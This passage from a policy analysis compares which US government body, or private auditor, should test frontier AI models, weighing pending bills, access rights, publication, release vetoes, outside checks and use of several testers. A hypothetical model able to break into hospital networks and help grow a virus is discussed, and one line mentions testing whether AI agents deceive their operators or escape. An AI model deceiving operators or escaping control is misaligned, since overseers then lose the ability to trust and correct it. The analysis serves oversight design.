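| Publication | Director may publish tests | Summaries of audits | Reports to developers and Congress |
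| Expires after | 5 years | 3 years | 7 years |
| Progress | Through House committee | Discussion draft | Sent to Senate committee |

Senators have also tried to write a wider bill. In September, negotiators wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

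Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks on the Republican leader's bill and published her own framework on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that under her plan NIST would write the standards, government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. This is a stricter approach than she had backed earlier, when she co-sponsored a bill from Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, to establish NIST's centre in law with voluntary standards.

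The November elections have probably made Cantwell's framework more important than any of the bills. Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, and she is likely to chair the committee that handles NIST. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse, and President Trump could still veto its replacement. Just after the elections, the White House said he had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers.

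### Contractors, a new agency and the White House

A national AI laboratory would be a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) with its own computers and permanent researchers. This would be more ambitious than the Federation of American Scientists' plan to use FFRDCs as independent assessors. Unlike testers at Los Alamos, the laboratory's staff would not have to share computers with weapons designers. But it would take years to build, and Congress would still have to choose an agency to sponsor it.

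The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses a different weakness: safety claims still rest on tests by developers or by evaluators they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. This would suit the auditing bills, because an auditor who depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

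Supporters of an independent agency want to separate testing from both promotion and spying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license the most capable models, though critics suspected that licensing would also keep out smaller rivals. A new agency would be less independent today than in 2023, because the president can now dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

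The administration itself backs the White House option, mainly arguing that Commerce coordinates badly. Some legislators also look to the White House for coordination. Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in a letter for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. But the White House can coordinate agencies without employing the testers.

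### One risky model, seven possible hosts

Suppose an American developer finishes a model and plans to release it in 30 days. The company's tests suggest the model can break into hospital networks and help a person with little training grow a dangerous virus. The government wants to know whether either is true.

Only the Energy Department, under S. 2938, would have a legal right to the model. It could demand the weights, code and training data, and a developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day and could not lawfully release the model. NIST and the NSA would have to ask for access. The NSA would ask for 30 days, which the White House cut from 90 in earlier drafts of the June order, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The White House has no right of access either, but few companies would want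 to refuse a president whose officials can restrict their exports. An FFRDC would have the same access as its sponsor, and Congress would decide what access a new agency had.

The FRONTIER Act would give a private auditor the right of access. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one and show it unredacted records and systems. But the auditor's main job would be to judge whether the company's safety framework and controls are adequate. It would have to report only every six months, though it could report more often if the risks called for it. On the six-month schedule, a model finished just after one report might be on sale for months before the next.

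The two dangers call for different experts. The NSA is the best judge of the hacking, but its review under the June order would not have to cover the virus. The Energy Department's laboratories could study both. NIST's centre could do much of the cyber work and borrow biologists through the TRAINS taskforce. An FFRDC may already have specialists with security clearances. A private auditor could subcontract the biology, but would probably lack access to secret intelligence. The White House would have to borrow almost everyone, and a new agency would have to recruit its staff. If clearances took 224 days, the average at Homeland Security in 2017, the model would have been on sale for more than six months before the first recruits could see classified material. At any host, a proper study of whether novices can grow the virus with the model's help could easily last longer than 30 days.

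If both fears prove justified, most of these hosts could do little except warn people. S. 2938 bars developers from releasing a model if they stay out of the programme or withhold material, but it does not require the model to pass. Because the bill sets no deadline for finishing tests, the department might delay a release by repeatedly asking for more data, but a company could fairly object that Congress had not given the department a veto. The NSA has no formal veto either, though it reportedly slows some models down. Under the Great American draft, the centre would refer suspected violations to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the transparency rules. The Commerce Secretary could use export controls again. A new agency, if Congress created one, could refuse a licence.

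H.R. 9363 would allow but not require NIST's director to publish the findings, so a superior could still order silence, as officials reportedly did in June. The Energy Department would report to the developer and summarise its results for Congress each year. The NSA would probably classify its findings, an FFRDC would usually need its sponsor's consent to publish, and the White House would publish what suited the president. A new agency could publish on its own authority if the law allowed it. The FRONTIER Act includes a useful safeguard that would require an auditor to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so neither could get it softened before the other saw it.

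At every government host, a department head or the president could overrule the testers, and a sponsor could ignore its FFRDC. Private auditors would answer to the under secretary, who could revoke an auditor's licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless the auditor had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give auditors a reason to report bad news, whereas most of the other proposals rely on the testers' conscience.

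### The hosts against the five functions

The example covers only some of a host's five functions. This table covers all of them, assuming Congress funds each proposal adequately. The last column shows how much a host's promotional work would threaten its testing.

| Host | Measurement research | Testing | Standards | Licensing | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Strong | Good, with borrowed secrets | Strong | No power | Some conflict |
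| Elsewhere in Commerce | Weak | Mostly by auditors | Fair | Possible but risky | Serious conflict |
| Energy Department | Good if protected | Best on nuclear weapons | Weak | Risky | Serious conflict |
| NSA | Strong but secret | Best on hacking | Poor | Unsuitable | Little; spying conflicts instead |
| FFRDC | Strong | Good | Advice only | Unsuitable | None of its own |
| White House | None | Weak | Poor | Fast but political | Serious conflict |
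| Independent agency | Good if funded | Slow to start | Good | Best suited | Little |

NIST gets its mark for research because its scientists published battery-additive results that the commerce secretary disliked. The Energy Department's mark is conditional because the Atomic Energy Commission moved money from safety experiments to its breeder reactor. A new agency would need a research budget like the one Congress gave the NRC in 1974. The NSA's research can be excellent, but outsiders could not find out where it got the constants in its random-number generator. An FFRDC would probably do good work, although laboratory staff who doubted the AEC's cooling rules were afraid to say so openly. A Commerce office that mainly licensed auditors could lose its own expertise, as the FAA did when it delegated work to Boeing. The White House has no laboratory and would depend on others for its evidence,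 as the AEC's regulators did.

NIST's centre assessed Kimi K3 in a week, and the Energy Department's weapons specialists helped build Anthropic's nuclear filter. The NSA exploited a Windows flaw for years before telling Microsoft, which shows both its skill and its conflict of interest. Britain's Huawei laboratory, whose security-cleared staff found serious defects, supports the mark given to federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). Private auditors should do better than Boeing's representatives, who judged their own employer. CISA's reorganisation was slow, and a new agency could face similar delays. The president dismissed CISA's director after the 2020 election, and testers inside the White House could face the same risk.

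The random-number generator is also why the NSA scores poorly on standards. NIST consults on its standards and companies adopt them, but it accepted that generator, and the White House told it to remove politically unwelcome subjects from its risk framework. The Energy Department gets a weak mark because the AEC issued its cooling rules before its task force had finished studying the problem. Japan's separate nuclear authority wrote stricter standards and made old reactors meet them. An FFRDC, like the NTSB, could only make recommendations. An office in Commerce that promotes the industry might reject expensive safeguards, as the FAA rejected smoke detectors in cargo holds.

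An independent agency rates best for licensing because Japan's authority has refused to let a reactor restart. The Departments of Energy and Commerce raise doubts because of the Atomic Energy Commission's permit for a reactor near Detroit and the Minerals Management Service's record on drilling. Britain's cyber centre avoids regulating companies so that they will confide in it, which is a good reason to keep the NSA out of licensing. NIST would still depend on companies' goodwill, as CISA did when companies stopped sharing data. The White House can act quickly, as it did in restricting Anthropic, but its officials quarrelled over those restrictions. Boeing's influence over its representatives is a reason not to let contractors decide on licences.

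The promotion column is based partly on Japan's economy ministry, whose nuclear inspectors rotated through the offices that promoted reactors. NIST is further from promotional work, but its distance is limited, since a commerce secretary tried to remove its director in 1953. The Energy Department has a new form of the AEC's conflict between promoting and regulating an industry, because it is building its research platform with the developers. The White House pressured the Minerals Management Service over offshore drilling without hosting the agency. Even an agency with no duty to promote an industry may keep the habit of doing so, as the NRC did before Three Mile Island.

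### Whether the tester should decide on release

Letting the tester decide would be quick, and a finding could not get lost on the way to another department. The people who ran the tests would also understand the tests' limits better than a minister reading a summary.

But if a model that the tester had approved caused harm, the tester would have to investigate its own decision, which the NTSB never has to do. A single body would also face all the industry's pressure. While access remains voluntary, a company that expected to be stopped could refuse to provide it, so Congress would need to make access compulsory before or when it gave the tester a veto.

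Separating testing from decision-making works only if someone has to respond to the tester. The transportation secretary must respond to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, but whoever makes decisions about AI would need to respond within a few days. H.R. 9363 doesn't require a response, and its confidentiality clause could stop the decision-maker from using some of the evidence. Cantwell's framework doesn't yet settle this point. A committee aide told Roll Call that the enforcement powers would emerge in later discussions and could include civil or criminal penalties.

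### Secrecy and outside checks

Some test results have to stay secret, at least until a developer has fixed the fault, but people outside the testing agency can still check them. S. 2938 calls for classified assessments by independent third parties where feasible, and an FFRDC could carry out similar assessments for another host.

Outside checkers would not have to repeat every test. Suppose a testing agency examines 40 models and its managers bury bad results for five of them. If a cleared team picks eight of the 40 at random and sees the full record for each, it has about a 69% chance of catching at least one of the five. If it picks 16, the chance is about 94%. These figures hold only if the checkers choose the models themselves and the records are complete.

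This kind of check protects officials and Congress from a dishonest tester, but the public learns very little from it unless the checkers can say openly whether a published summary is fair. The public reports of the AEC's expert panel are a precedent. H.R. 9363 would exempt what companies supplied from freedom-of-information requests, which makes a published summary more important.

### One tester or several

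Using several testers may seem wasteful when so few people can do the work. Each extra tester also needs the model, which gives thieves another place to steal it from, and the developer has to answer the same questions again.

The benefit of adding a second tester depends on how different the two testers are. If each misses a dangerous ability with probability p, and their mistakes have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 30%, two testers with unrelated methods (ρ = 0) would both miss the ability 9% of the time. If they shared benchmarks and ρ were 0.5, they would both miss it 19.5% of the time. If they made identical mistakes, they would both miss it 30% of the time, as often as one tester alone.

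Extra testers are less attractive if each has a veto. If each tester wrongly fails 5% of safe models and their errors are independent, two testers would block nearly 10% of safe models. This favours letting several bodies report concerns and having one body decide how to respond.

The testers could also divide the work. Cantwell's aide suggested that national security specialists should test whether models help with biological and nuclear weapons, while outside groups might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators or escape. The example model would then go to a hacking team and a biology team, and a third body would combine the results. Someone would need the authority to make all three cooperate, which the TRAINS taskforce lacks.

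### The price of moving now

CISA took five years to settle into its new structure. The centre proposed in the Great American draft would expire after three, so a slow reorganisation could outlast it. But CAISSI has only about 30 people and should move much faster. If each of them lost a fifth of a year to the move, that would add up to six person-years, or about $1.5 million at $250,000 per person per year. A host that could add $5 million a year would soon make up for that.

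The larger risk is losing staff. The three best specialists could most easily find other jobs, and if they left, the centre would lose far more than a tenth of its ability. Developers might also want to renegotiate their testing agreements, and a company that had become wary of testing could use the occasion to drop out. UK AISI's experience since July is only partly reassuring, because its funding and purpose stayed much the same.

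Congress could provide many of the supposed benefits of moving the centre while leaving it at NIST. It could raise NIST's budget, give the centre a legal right to access models, or require the Energy Department and the NSA to lend it specialists. A move makes more sense when only the new host can provide the benefit, such as daily contact with people who know nuclear secrets.

Waiting could also make the centre harder to move. If Congress raised the budget to $100 million, the centre might have several hundred staff within a few years, and moving it would then be much more like reorganising CISA. The study in H.R. 9363 would be a sensible way to estimate all this, but the Commerce Secretary may decide not to carry it out, and it would consider only moves within the Commerce Department.
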